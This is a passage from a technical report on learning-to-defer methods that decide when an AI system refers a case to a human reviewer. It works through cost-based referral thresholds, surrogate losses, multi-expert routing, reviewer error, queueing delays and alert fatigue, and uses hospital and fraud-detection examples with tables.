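2. If it defers, the expected loss is the human's chance of error on this case plus the consultation, e_H + c.
3. It should therefore defer when e_M − e_H > c.

If an error costs R times as much as a consultation, c is 1/R. With a perfect reviewer, e_H is zero and the rule simplifies to referring any case whose chance of error exceeds 1/R.

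Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma-detection model that is unreliable on the rare non-pigmented kind. Sending those cases to a doctor may not help, because the doctor may be even worse at spotting them. The table uses invented numbers and R = 20, with costs in units of one consultation.

| Case | Model's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error | Cost of keeping | Cost of deferring | Better choice |
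|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual dark mole | 10% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.4 | Defer |
| Ordinary mole | 6% | 2% | 1.2 | 1.4 | Keep |
| Possible non-pigmented melanoma | 30% | 40% | 6.0 | 9.0 | Keep |

A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer all three cases, since the model has more than a 5% chance of error on each. The model should keep the third case, even though it is least sure about that one. It should also keep the second, where the doctor is better but not by enough to justify the consultation.

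Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the human's expected loss is the same for every case. If a doctor were equally likely to err on every case, with a 2% error rate, the threshold would only rise from 5% to 7%. Learning about the reviewer helps when the reviewer's errors are more common in some kinds of cases than in others.

They tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using separate classifiers with information that the model lacked as simulated decision-makers. In one test they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's predictions for one group, such as younger defendants, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The trained system deferred less often on that group than on the others, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone.

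Combining a classifier with a human reviewer can also be less fair than using either alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared a classifier, a simulated reviewer and a system that gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right. They measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hate speech than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier, 0.03 for the reviewer and 0.45 for the combined system.

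### Surrogate losses

Developers usually train a neural network by changing its parameters in small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss. The system loss counts errors, so it stays the same until a decision changes, and then it jumps. Most small steps change no decision, so developers can't use this loss to tell which direction to move the parameters in.

Developers usually minimise a smooth function, called a *surrogate loss*, in place of the system loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it also minimises the system loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. If the surrogate is not consistent, more training can lead to the wrong deferral rule.

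Mozannar and Sontag show that a natural extension of Madras and colleagues' loss to more than two answers is not consistent. When they tried it on photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, so keeping a case always appeared to give a lower loss than deferring it.

Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives every answer, including "defer", a positive score, and the scores add up to 1. For each training case,

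surrogate loss = −log(score of the right answer) − E × log(score of "defer"),

where E is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for predicting correctly, and the second rewards it for deferring when the human was right. Write p for the probability of an answer and q for the probability that the human is right. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a score of p/(1 + q) for each answer and q/(1 + q) for "defer". Because the divisor is the same, "defer" has the highest score exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

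For example, suppose the two possible answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the human is right 80% of the time on such cases. The two answers score 0.39 and 0.17, and deferring scores 0.44, so the system defers.

A simpler method is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the human is right, then compare their confidence. This method is also consistent, but the first model's training doesn't take into account which cases the human will handle. A model with limited capacity or little data does better if its training concentrates on the cases it will handle itself. With 2,000 training photographs, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler one.

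Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes that the model can represent every rule, and no real model can. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) discusses a second guarantee, *realizable consistency*, which requires that minimising the surrogate finds a rule with no errors whenever the model can represent one. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks this property even for simple models. The 2025 paper constructs losses for several experts that have it, and proves that at least one of them is also consistent in the first sense.

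### Estimating how often the reviewer is right

A system can choose correctly between deciding a case itself and deferring to a human, yet still give poor probability estimates. Mozannar and Sontag's scores imply an estimate of the human's chance of being right, d/(1 − d), where d is the score for "defer". When d is above one half, this estimate exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such estimates for 39.4% of test images in a simulation with ten categories.

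They replaced the shared scores with separate yes/no classifiers, one for each answer and one for whether the human will be right. Each produces a probability between 0 and 1, and the combined loss is still consistent. In the same simulation, the average gap between the human's estimated and actual reliability fell from 7.6% (after capping the impossible values at 1) to 3.0%. Accuracy was similar or better in classifying hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions.

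The deferral rule compares e_M − e_H, the model's error rate minus the human's, with c, the cost of deferring, so it depends on good estimates of both error rates. A hospital that has these estimates can raise c when staff time becomes scarcer. If it has only a system trained to choose between keeping and deferring, it has to retrain that system when c changes.

### Adding deferral to a fixed model

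Training the model and the deferral rule together is impractical for a large language model that takes weeks or months to train. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) proposed leaving the model as it is and training only a router. The router chooses between the model and several experts, which may be people or larger models. Each expert's cost is a penalty for being wrong plus a fixed charge for being consulted.

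For each training case, the loss encourages the router to choose each decision-maker with a weight of 1 minus that decision-maker's cost. The model gets a weight of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. An expert who was right but has a consultation cost of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. The paper also bounds how far the resulting rule can be from the best one. With a standard logistic loss and flexible enough models, the bound is proportional to the square root of the remaining training error, so cutting that error to a quarter halves the bound.

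Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training lets a model specialise in the cases it will keep, which a fixed model can't do. But if the reviewers are away, the specialised model has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

### Unequal costs in training

Most of these surrogates count every wrong answer as 1. Developers can introduce unequal costs in two ways.

The first approach gives every possible action its own cost on each training case. Mozannar and Sontag provide a consistent surrogate for this, which weights each action by the highest cost on that case minus the action's own cost. In the earlier example of deciding whether a patient needs a call back, a wrong "no" costs 100, a wrong "yes" costs 10, and a review by someone who gets it right costs 2.

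| Action | Weight if the patient needed a call | Weight if not | Average weight at a 5% chance of needing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 100 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Answer "no" | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Refer | 98 | 8 | 12.5 |

The network learns scores proportional to the last column, so it refers the case, which matches the result of the cost calculation in the first section. If the reviewer got a training case wrong, the cost of that mistake is added to the 2.

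The second way is to multiply the whole loss on a case by the cost of getting that case wrong. A missed call would then count ten times as much in training as a needless one. This is easy to add to existing software, but it distorts the model's probabilities just as rebalancing the training data does.

With unequal costs, the system has to learn which kinds of mistakes the reviewer makes, as well as the reviewer's overall accuracy. When a nurse is wrong on 10% of some type of message, her mistakes add an expected cost of 1 if they are all needless calls and 10 if they are all missed ones.

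### DeCCaF: nine analysts and a fraud model

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints"), a system for teams with limited time whose errors have unequal costs. The system handles bank account applications from a public set of one million synthetic applications based on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model flags suspicious applications, and either an automatic classifier or one of nine analysts then accepts or rejects each flagged application.

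DeCCaF has three parts:

- The classifier estimates the probability that a flagged application is fraudulent.
- A *human expertise model* estimates the probability that a particular analyst would judge it correctly. It takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn about the whole team from records in which only one analyst saw each application.
- A solver assigns a whole batch of applications at once. It looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions that respects each analyst's quota. Without quotas, a system might send everything to its best analyst.

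The analysts are simulated, with errors generated by a formula that depends on the details of the application and the alert model's score. About 2,900 past decisions per analyst are available for training. The researchers varied how many applications the alert model flagged and the ratio of the cost of accepting a fraudulent application to the cost of rejecting a genuine one. This ratio compares errors in final decisions, not missed and unneeded referrals. For each combination of settings, they averaged 25 runs with different training data and quotas.

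The table gives the average cost per 100 flagged applications, where accepting one fraudulent application costs 1. The one-vs-all column shows results for an adapted version of the method from *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, which extends Verma and Nalisnick's approach to a team of experts.

| Genuine applications flagged | Cost ratio of the two errors | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
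|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% but don't state the baseline in the abstract. Based on the figures in the table, the cost is about 9% lower than with one-vs-all and 13% lower than with random assignment.

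The gain was least certain at the highest cost ratio. With fewer alerts and a ratio of 88, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of runs, a result consistent with chance. At that ratio, the human expertise model ranked the analysts' decisions worse than chance at every alert rate. The classifier alone did no better than rejecting every flagged application. High ratios make learning difficult because a few rare cases carry almost all the weight.

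The experiment also doesn't test how many cases should go to people, which is the main question about referral. To measure how well DeCCaF matched cases to people, the researchers fixed everyone's share in advance, giving the classifier and each analyst about a tenth of the alerts. Humans therefore decided about 90% of the alerts at every cost ratio. The results do show that it helps to choose carefully who gets which case.

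The solver also has a weakness, because it gives every application equal weight when it adds up the reweighted probabilities of a correct decision. At a ratio of 17.5, an application with a 50% chance of being fraudulent has about eight times as much at stake as one with a 1% chance. When the best analyst has time for only one of them, the total that the solver maximises does not reflect that difference. Multiplying each application's probabilities by its expected stake would correct this.

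### Buying fewer human answers

Most methods for training a system to defer to several experts need every expert's answer to every training case, which is expensive when the experts are doctors. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of answers needed during training. Its budget doesn't limit how often the trained system may defer.

The algorithm keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the data. For each new case it picks one expert at random, then consults them with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about that expert. If all the rules agree, another answer would add little information. The algorithm gives extra weight to answers it was unlikely to request, so that the sample stays representative. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

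Its strongest guarantee on the number of queries assumes that, for every case, at least one expert has zero cost. A large pool of specialised models might come close to meeting this assumption, but the staff on a hospital ward at night probably would not.

### Cascades that end with a human

Many current systems try a small language model first, then a larger one, and call a person last. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, set the thresholds of such a cascade by minimising

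risk = P(error without referral) + λ_c × computing cost + λ_a × P(referral).

The weight λ_a is the number of errors that one referral counts as, so it corresponds to 1/R. After an answer, a model estimates the chance that the answer is right, and a statistical model fitted to 100 examples corrects that estimate. The corrected estimate determines whether the small model's answer is good enough, while the spread of the estimate determines whether the case goes to a human.

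The cascade can therefore send out an answer from the larger model that has only a 5% chance of being right, because the estimate of that chance has little spread. Under the rule derived above, that case should go to a human at any reasonable R.

The cascade also treats the human as always right. In Madras and colleagues' terms, it learns to reject rather than to defer, because it treats the human's expected loss as the same on every case. It updates its thresholds using the human's answers, but it gets those answers only for the cases it refers. If it wrongly keeps a certain kind of case, it gets no feedback to correct the mistake, so missed referrals are the errors it is least able to learn from.

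### Learned escalation in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a small separate model to predict when a language model has misjudged whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. Its inputs include the probabilities of the language model's possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it labeled the case inconclusive. The language model attributes an inconclusive case either to missing evidence, in which case a senior reviewer should look at it, or to an unclear policy, which someone should revise. This distinction is useful for referral in general, because another reviewer can't settle a question that the rules leave open.

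The system escalates an item when the predicted chance of a correct judgement is too low. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error, so R is about 1.6. They report that, on one set of texts, the expected cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $132 with the best simple confidence signal to $38, while escalations fell from 331 to 148.

The $38 is too low, because the published formula charges for each error the system misses and also subtracts the cost of each error it catches. Working back from the published totals, an error costs about $0.85 and a review $0.54, and the system caught about 100 of 150 errors. A plain count then looks like this:

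| Policy | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the language model | 0 | 150 | $127 |
| Best simple signal | 331 | about 47 | about $219 |
| Learned escalation | 148 | about 50 | about $123 |

Learned escalation is still far better than the simple signal, but only slightly better than having no reviewers. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, at least 64% of the escalated items must be errors for review not to raise the total cost, and here about 68% were. The formula makes escalation look worthwhile at half the break-even rate, so it would also lead the developers to choose the wrong threshold.

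On a second set, of short videos in twelve languages, learned escalation had the lowest reported cost for most of the nine language models, but it gave little or no gain for several of them.

### Scarce data and changing teams

Learning to defer requires records of what people decided on the same kinds of case, along with the right answers, and few organisations have many such records. To make do with fewer, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on 5,000 images with human answers to predict where people go wrong, then used its predictions for 50,000 more. The combined system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the average person alone. But the task was simple, and fifty people had labelled every image. Alves and colleagues found that costs rose for both DeCCaF and one-vs-all when there was less training data. The hospital has only 50 value questions a week to divide among all its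 staff, so it might wait years for enough decisions from each of them.

A cost ratio applied through training weights also becomes fixed in the trained system. DeCCaF accepts new quotas every day, but changing the cost ratio requires retraining both of its models. Elkan's advice to train on the original data and apply the costs afterwards would avoid this retraining, provided the system separately estimates how often each person makes each kind of error.

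Reviewers change as well. New staff have no record, and experienced staff may improve or, as the next section discusses, tire. Deferral also affects which cases they see. Alves and colleagues warn that a system might give its best analyst all the hardest cases, so that her measured performance falls below that of other analysts. They suggest occasionally sending everyone randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide fresh training data.

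### When past decisions are the answer key

Calculating the system loss requires a correct answer that doesn't come from the reviewer. Fraud may come to light later and a biopsy can confirm a melanoma, but many organisations only have a record of what their staff decided. If those decisions are treated as correct, the estimated e_H is zero for every case, and the system defers whenever its chance of disagreeing with past staff exceeds c. It would send the doctor the non-pigmented melanomas that she tends to miss, and would count the model as wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with her.

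Value questions are harder because no later event will reveal whether the frail man should have had his operation. The basic loss also gives the system no reason to refer a question it can answer confidently. In Mozannar and Sontag's general version of the loss, the cost of keeping a case can depend on the case, so the hospital could set that cost to R for any question that patients and staff should decide, even when the model's answer matches theirs. Each training case would then need a label showing whether it was such a question.

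## Reviewer error, limited capacity and alert fatigue

The calculations so far give an unneeded referral a fixed cost of 1, the price of fifteen minutes of someone's time. But an unneeded referral can also delay other patients when reviewers are busy, and it can make reviewers less attentive, so that they miss some of the cases that do need them. The size of both harms depends on how many other referrals the reviewers are getting, so a fixed cost per referral can be badly wrong.

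### Reviewers who make mistakes

Even reviewers who never tire can make a system less accurate if they are right less often than the machine on the referred cases. Yu and colleagues tested this on their river-temperature forecasts with a simulated reviewer who gave wrong answers at a set rate. The forecasts were right on 92.7% of all days and on about 93% of the days the system referred. The referred days were no harder than average, because misses were penalized so heavily that the system referred many days on which the forecast was almost certainly right.

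Without review, decisions were right 92.7% of the time, and a reviewer had to be right more than 93% of the time to improve on that. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, while one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time and the system took this into account, it cut its referrals from 44.0% of days to 36.8%, but accuracy still fell to 84.2%.

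Accuracy is a poor guide to cost here, because a missed warm day cost 100 and a false alarm only 3. The published costs imply that about nine in ten of the reviewer's mistakes were false alarms. Even with the 70% reviewer, the system cost 1.56 units a day, compared with about 2.6 for acting on the unadjusted forecasts. But an automatic rule that used no reviewers and set its warning threshold to suit the costs came to 0.60. An organisation considering reviewers should compare them with such a rule, because the unadjusted forecasts are too easy to beat.

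Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, looked for the reviewer error rate at which referral stops being worthwhile. They used 15 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmission. For each case, the system produced a set of possible answers designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. It acted if the set contained exactly one answer and referred the case otherwise. They set the cost of a miss at 10, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5.

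With perfect reviewers, the average cost was 0.313 per case, against 0.510 for a classifier that used a cost-based threshold and never referred. Under the study's standard settings, referral lowered the average cost only when reviewers were wrong on fewer than 18% of cases. That limit varies with the three costs and with how good the classifier is.

This system referred an average of 71.9% of cases across all the runs. In the hospital, that would be 719 cases a week, about five times as many as system A sends. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their model holds the reviewers' error rate constant, and that a heavy load would probably raise it. A policy that refers this many cases could push its reviewers' error rate past the 18% limit.

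### Delay when the queue is full

Singh and colleagues also describe what happens when referrals arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. The queue is stable only if the arrival rate is below the number of reviewers multiplied by the rate at which each one reviews cases. Delays become serious well before the arrival rate reaches that limit, because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

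Suppose the hospital has one reviewer on duty for 80 hours a week, who takes 15 minutes per case on average and can therefore handle 320 cases. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = 15 minutes × u/(1 − u),

where u is the share of capacity in use.

| Referrals per week | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
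| 140 (system A) | 44% | 12 minutes |
| 287 (system B) | 90% | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 310 | 97% | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| 330 | 103% | Grows without limit |

B sends about twice as many referrals as A, but its wait is eleven times as long. Needed referrals wait in the same queue as unneeded ones. If an answer to a patient's question is useful only before tomorrow's operation, a review the day after the operation is as bad as a missed referral. An evaluation that counts referrals would still record it as a success.

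According to the summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a tiny group has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. In a statement about its dispute with the New York Times over access to users' chats, OpenAI describes a plan that would keep the human workload small. Automated systems would detect safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, vetted team.

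A narrow rule like this keeps the queue short and protects privacy, since an unneeded referral here lets a stranger read a private conversation. But software alone handles every case below the threshold. The right threshold depends on the cost ratio, and a team that can't keep up may raise it for lack of staff, without anyone deciding that missed cases matter less.

### Overload and desensitization

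Most of the evidence on reviewers' attention comes from hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them about tests. These alerts are advice rather than referrals, because the doctor would have made the decision anyway. But both raise the question of how people respond to a stream of mostly unimportant messages.

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention or response as messages multiply or repeat. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for it. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get too much information to separate the useful alerts from the rest. If so, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of alerts. The second is desensitization, in which people stop noticing a message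 they have seen many times. If so, clinicians should accept a new alert less often after its first months.

Alert fatigue caused by overload is a reason to send fewer alerts, while fatigue caused by desensitization is a reason to retire old alerts or change how they look.

The researchers analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They had no practical way to judge whether each alert was useful, so they used repeated alerts as a stand-in for unhelpful ones. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

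The results for reminders mostly supported overload:

- Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the others.
- Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% lower acceptance rate.
- The number of visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

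To test whether clinicians became desensitized, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and 46 clinicians. Acceptance did not decline over time. But in an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation well. The acceptance rate for drug alerts was of little use for testing either theory, because it was below 1% and had almost no room to fall.

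If the 30% figure describes cause and effect, each extra reminder multiplies the acceptance rate by 0.7. The number of reminders accepted per visit is then proportional to k × 0.7^k, where k is the number sent. This is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three and 0.96 for four, so a fourth reminder would reduce the total number that the clinician accepts. However, the figure comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who receive many reminders may differ in other ways. A trial that varied the number of reminders at random would provide much stronger evidence.

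The finding about repeats suggests an easy way to improve referral systems. If an AI has already referred a patient's question about resuscitation, it could add later messages on the same subject to the open referral instead of starting new ones. Staff would have fewer cases to open and would still receive every value question.

### What override and approval rates can show

Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul for the first 18 months of a new record system. The system showed drug alerts as a line of text beneath the prescription instead of in a pop-up window. The doctors received 2.7 million alerts and overrode 61.9% of them, towards the lower end of the 49–96% range that Ancker and colleagues gave for earlier studies.

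The override rate began to rise more steeply after about a year. On average, it was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger for doctors who received more alerts, and larger for trainees and fellows than for senior staff.

This looks like desensitization, but the alerts also became more frequent after the first year, so overload could explain the rise too. The New York study may have missed such a slow change because it included new reminders that had been running for as little as six months. The two studies are fairly good evidence that alert volume matters, but they leave the effect of time uncertain.

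Neither study shows how many important alerts the doctors ignored. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, and they point out that chart reviews often show that overrides are. A doctor may override 62% of alerts because of fatigue or because those alerts are wrong.

The approval rate for an AI agent's permission requests barely distinguishes users who review them carefully from users who approve them unread. An agent that writes software may ask its user to approve each command before running it. Suppose 1% of these commands are harmful. A user who checks every request carefully will stop all the harmful commands and approve the other 99%, while a user who never reads the requests will approve 100%.

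The useful number is the share of harmful requests that users reject. A developer could measure it by occasionally inserting a request that a careful user should refuse, in a setting where approving it does no damage. Until someone measures this share, the number of requests an agent makes is weak evidence of how much protection its user is getting.

### The hospital's choice with tired reviewers

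The hospital's comparison of systems A and B assumed that staff recognise every needed referral. Suppose instead that they recognise one with a probability that falls as the week's referrals increase:

probability = 0.95 − 0.001 × weekly referrals.

Staff who mistake a value question for a routine one let the AI's answer stand, which causes the same harm as a missed referral.

| | System A | System B |
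|---|---|---|
| Weekly referrals | 140 | 287 |
| Chance that staff recognise a needed case | 81.0% | 66.3% |
| Value questions the AI keeps | 10 | 3 |
| Value questions staff fail to recognise | 7.6 | 15.8 |
| Total missed | 17.6 | 18.8 |
| Unneeded referrals | 100 | 240 |

A now misses fewer value questions than B and makes fewer unneeded referrals, so it is better than B at every cost ratio. When reviewers were perfect, B was the better choice above R = 20. A manager who bought B to reduce missed value questions would now have more of them than with A.

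The result depends on the slope of 0.001, which is invented. If the probability that staff recognize a value question falls by s for each weekly referral, A misses 12 + 5,600s value questions and B misses 5.35 + 13,489s. The two are equal when s is about 0.00084. Below that, B still misses fewer, but the ratio at which it becomes worth its extra referrals can be much higher than 20.

| Recognition lost per 100 referrals | Missed with A | Missed with B | B is cheaper when R is above |
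|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 5.4 | 21 |
| 2.5 points | 13.4 | 8.7 | 30 |
| 5 points | 14.8 | 12.1 | 52 |
| 7.5 points | 16.2 | 15.5 | 191 |
| 10 points | 17.6 | 18.8 | Never |

The hospital therefore has to measure the slope on its own wards. It could randomly assign weeks to one of two AI thresholds and have a second team, with no time pressure, check the referrals for value questions the regular staff missed. Comparing naturally busy weeks with quiet ones would be less reliable, because the patients differ too.

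At the break-even slope, staff would recognise about 83% of needed cases at A's load and 71% at B's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would have to observe roughly 180 needed cases at each load. With 40 to 47 needed referrals a week, that would take about a month at each setting. Planting known cases in the queue would be quicker, but it would add to the load, and staff may learn to spot the planted cases.

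### A threshold that includes attention

The same reasoning changes the rule for a single case. Suppose staff already receive N needed referrals a week and recognise each with probability a. The AI is considering one more case, which needs a human with probability p.

1. Referring it prevents p × a missed cases on average.
2. It also lowers the chance of recognition by s for each of the N needed referrals, which causes s × N missed cases.
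3. It wastes staff time if the case is routine, which has an expected cost of 1 − p.
4. Referring is worthwhile when R(pa − sN) > 1 − p, which gives

p > (1 + RsN)/(1 + Ra).

At system A's load, N is 40 and a is 0.81. With s at 0.001, every 25 extra routine cases cause reviewers to miss one more value question among the cases already in the queue.

| R | Perfect reviewers | 81% recognition, no fatigue | 81% recognition, with fatigue |
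|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5.1% |

Constant reviewer error barely changes the threshold, but fatigue changes it a great deal. In the original formula, a high enough cost ratio R justifies referring almost any case. Once each referral reduces the attention reviewers give to the others, the threshold can't fall below sN/a, which is 4.9% here, however serious a miss is. Below that level, an extra referral causes more misses than it prevents, so a higher R increases the net harm.

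The figures hold for small changes around A's present load. A large change in the threshold would also change N and a, so the hospital would have to recalculate them.

### FALCON

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to make this trade-off across a whole working session. Earlier learning-to-defer methods, including those in the previous section, treat a reviewer as equally reliable on the first case and the hundredth. Their method, FALCON, takes into account both the case and how many cases the reviewer has already handled.

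The simulated reviewer first warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases handled so far, accuracy follows two formulas:

- up to the peak: start + (peak − start) × (n/n_peak)²
- after the peak: base + (peak − base)/(1 + exp(k(n − n_mid)))

The second formula describes an S-shaped decline from the peak towards the base, where k sets the steepness and n_mid marks the halfway point. In one example session of 100 images, the reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, is almost perfect after 5 cases, then falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

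Each referral adds 1 to n, while a case the AI keeps leaves it unchanged. Each decision therefore affects how reliable the reviewer will be later, so the system can't judge cases separately. The researchers formulated the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the next situation and a cumulative total must stay within limits. They trained FALCON by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct final decision and penalising it when the reviewer's share of the work left a set range. For example, to have the AI decide about 40% of cases, they set that range at 55–65%.

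They compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image collections, including colon tissue slides and general photographs. The measure was accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. FALCON led the best rival on every collection, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On the photographs, the researchers also varied how fast the reviewer tired:

| Simulated reviewer | Best rival, trained on this pattern | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best rival, pattern not singled out in training | FALCON, pattern not singled out in training |
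|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

When every method had trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 points with the steady reviewer to 5.0 with the one who tired rapidly, as expected if the gain comes from tracking fatigue. Dividing the work between human and AI beat using the better of the two alone only when the reviewer tired, and it then did so for every method.

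A further test suggests that memory alone isn't enough. The researchers gave an ordinary deferral method the same kind of memory but trained it in the usual way. The method's performance improved when the AI kept most cases and got worse when the human took most of them.

All the reviewers in these experiments were simulated. The closest the paper comes to real data is a curve from an earlier study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best when the simulated reviewer followed that curve. The model also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery until the next session.

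Two other assumptions matter more for the hospital. FALCON's reward counts every error as 1, so it would need a cost ratio to treat a missed value question as worse than a wasted referral. It also assumes that the reviewer tires at the same rate whether or not the referrals are needed. The results on repeated reminders suggest that people respond less when many messages are uninformative. If so, 140 referrals may dull attention more when 100 of them are routine than when 50 are, and a model of fatigue should count unneeded referrals separately.

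### Caps, prices and response curves

The simplest way to protect reviewers is a hard cap, such as 140 referrals a week or DeCCaF's quotas for fraud analysts. The cap keeps the load within a range where the hospital knows how well its staff perform, and it doesn't require an estimate of the slope. Yu and colleagues show how to use a limited number of reviews when the value of each review doesn't depend on the others. The system ranks cases by the cost a review is expected to save, then refers from the top until it reaches the cap or the expected saving falls to zero.

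The system should be free to refer fewer cases than the cap allows. A quota that fixes the share of cases reviewed makes the system refer some on which a review is expected to do harm. Yu and colleagues imposed such quotas in one of their tests and note that an upper limit would have led to the same cost or a lower one.

A cap on referrals doesn't adjust to how many people need help. If a ward had 100 value questions in a week instead of 50 and A's error rates stayed the same, A would refer about 175 cases, 80 of which would need a human. A cap of 140 would make A decide 35 of those cases itself, including some value questions. In effect, the hospital would be applying a lower cost ratio in a week when more patients needed a human. Singh and colleagues' cap has the same effect, because it limits referrals by letting the system's answer sets miss the right answer more often.

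The hospital could instead count a penalty for each referral on top of the staff time. Referrals could then rise in a week with more value questions, because a case would still go to staff whenever its expected benefit exceeded the penalty. In the threshold formula above, the right penalty for using staff attention is R × s × N. At system A's load, this is 0.8 units when R is 20 and 4 units when R is 100, so the hospital must choose R before it can set the penalty.

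If the reviewer's accuracy declines linearly, a fixed penalty per referral works fairly well for one ward. The right penalty is 0.8 at A's load and 0.94 at B's, because the number of needed referrals hardly changes. On a ward with 200 value questions a week, the right penalty would be about four times as high. A fixed penalty also fails when the decline is S-shaped. In the FALCON example, an extra case during the warm-up improves the reviewer's later accuracy, but an eleventh case reduces it by about 0.2 points and a thirty-eighth by about 0.75. A penalty that is right on average would send too few cases to a fresh reviewer and too many to one who is starting to tire.

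A response curve estimates recognition at each load, which avoids these problems because the system can calculate the effect of each referral. The curve can also show when another reviewer would be worth the money. If a second reviewer halved B's load per person, and the slope applied to each person's load, recognition would rise from 66% to 81%, and B would miss about 12 value questions a week instead of 19.

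The curve is also the easiest of the three to get wrong. A straight line fitted between 140 and 287 referrals gives little information about what happens at 500, and the invented line reaches zero at 950. The curve may also differ between day and night staff or change as people get used to the system. A cautious hospital would start with a cap near its present load and vary the load below that cap to measure the response. It would raise the cap only if staff still recognised needed cases at the higher load.

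## Irreversible harm and the cost of a missed referral

The harm of a missed referral depends partly on what people can still do when they discover it. Staff can move an appointment back if a hospital's AI wrongly changes it, but they can't take back a diagnosis that it wrongly sends to a patient's brother. Severity is how bad an outcome is, while reversibility is how much of it people can undo once they know more.

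### The value of learning before acting

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of turning out well, worth +10, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, worth −10. The AI can act now or refer the case to a reviewer, who costs 1 and always finds out how the action would turn out. If it would turn out badly, nobody acts.

| Choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
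|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, damage permanent | +10 | −10 | 2 |
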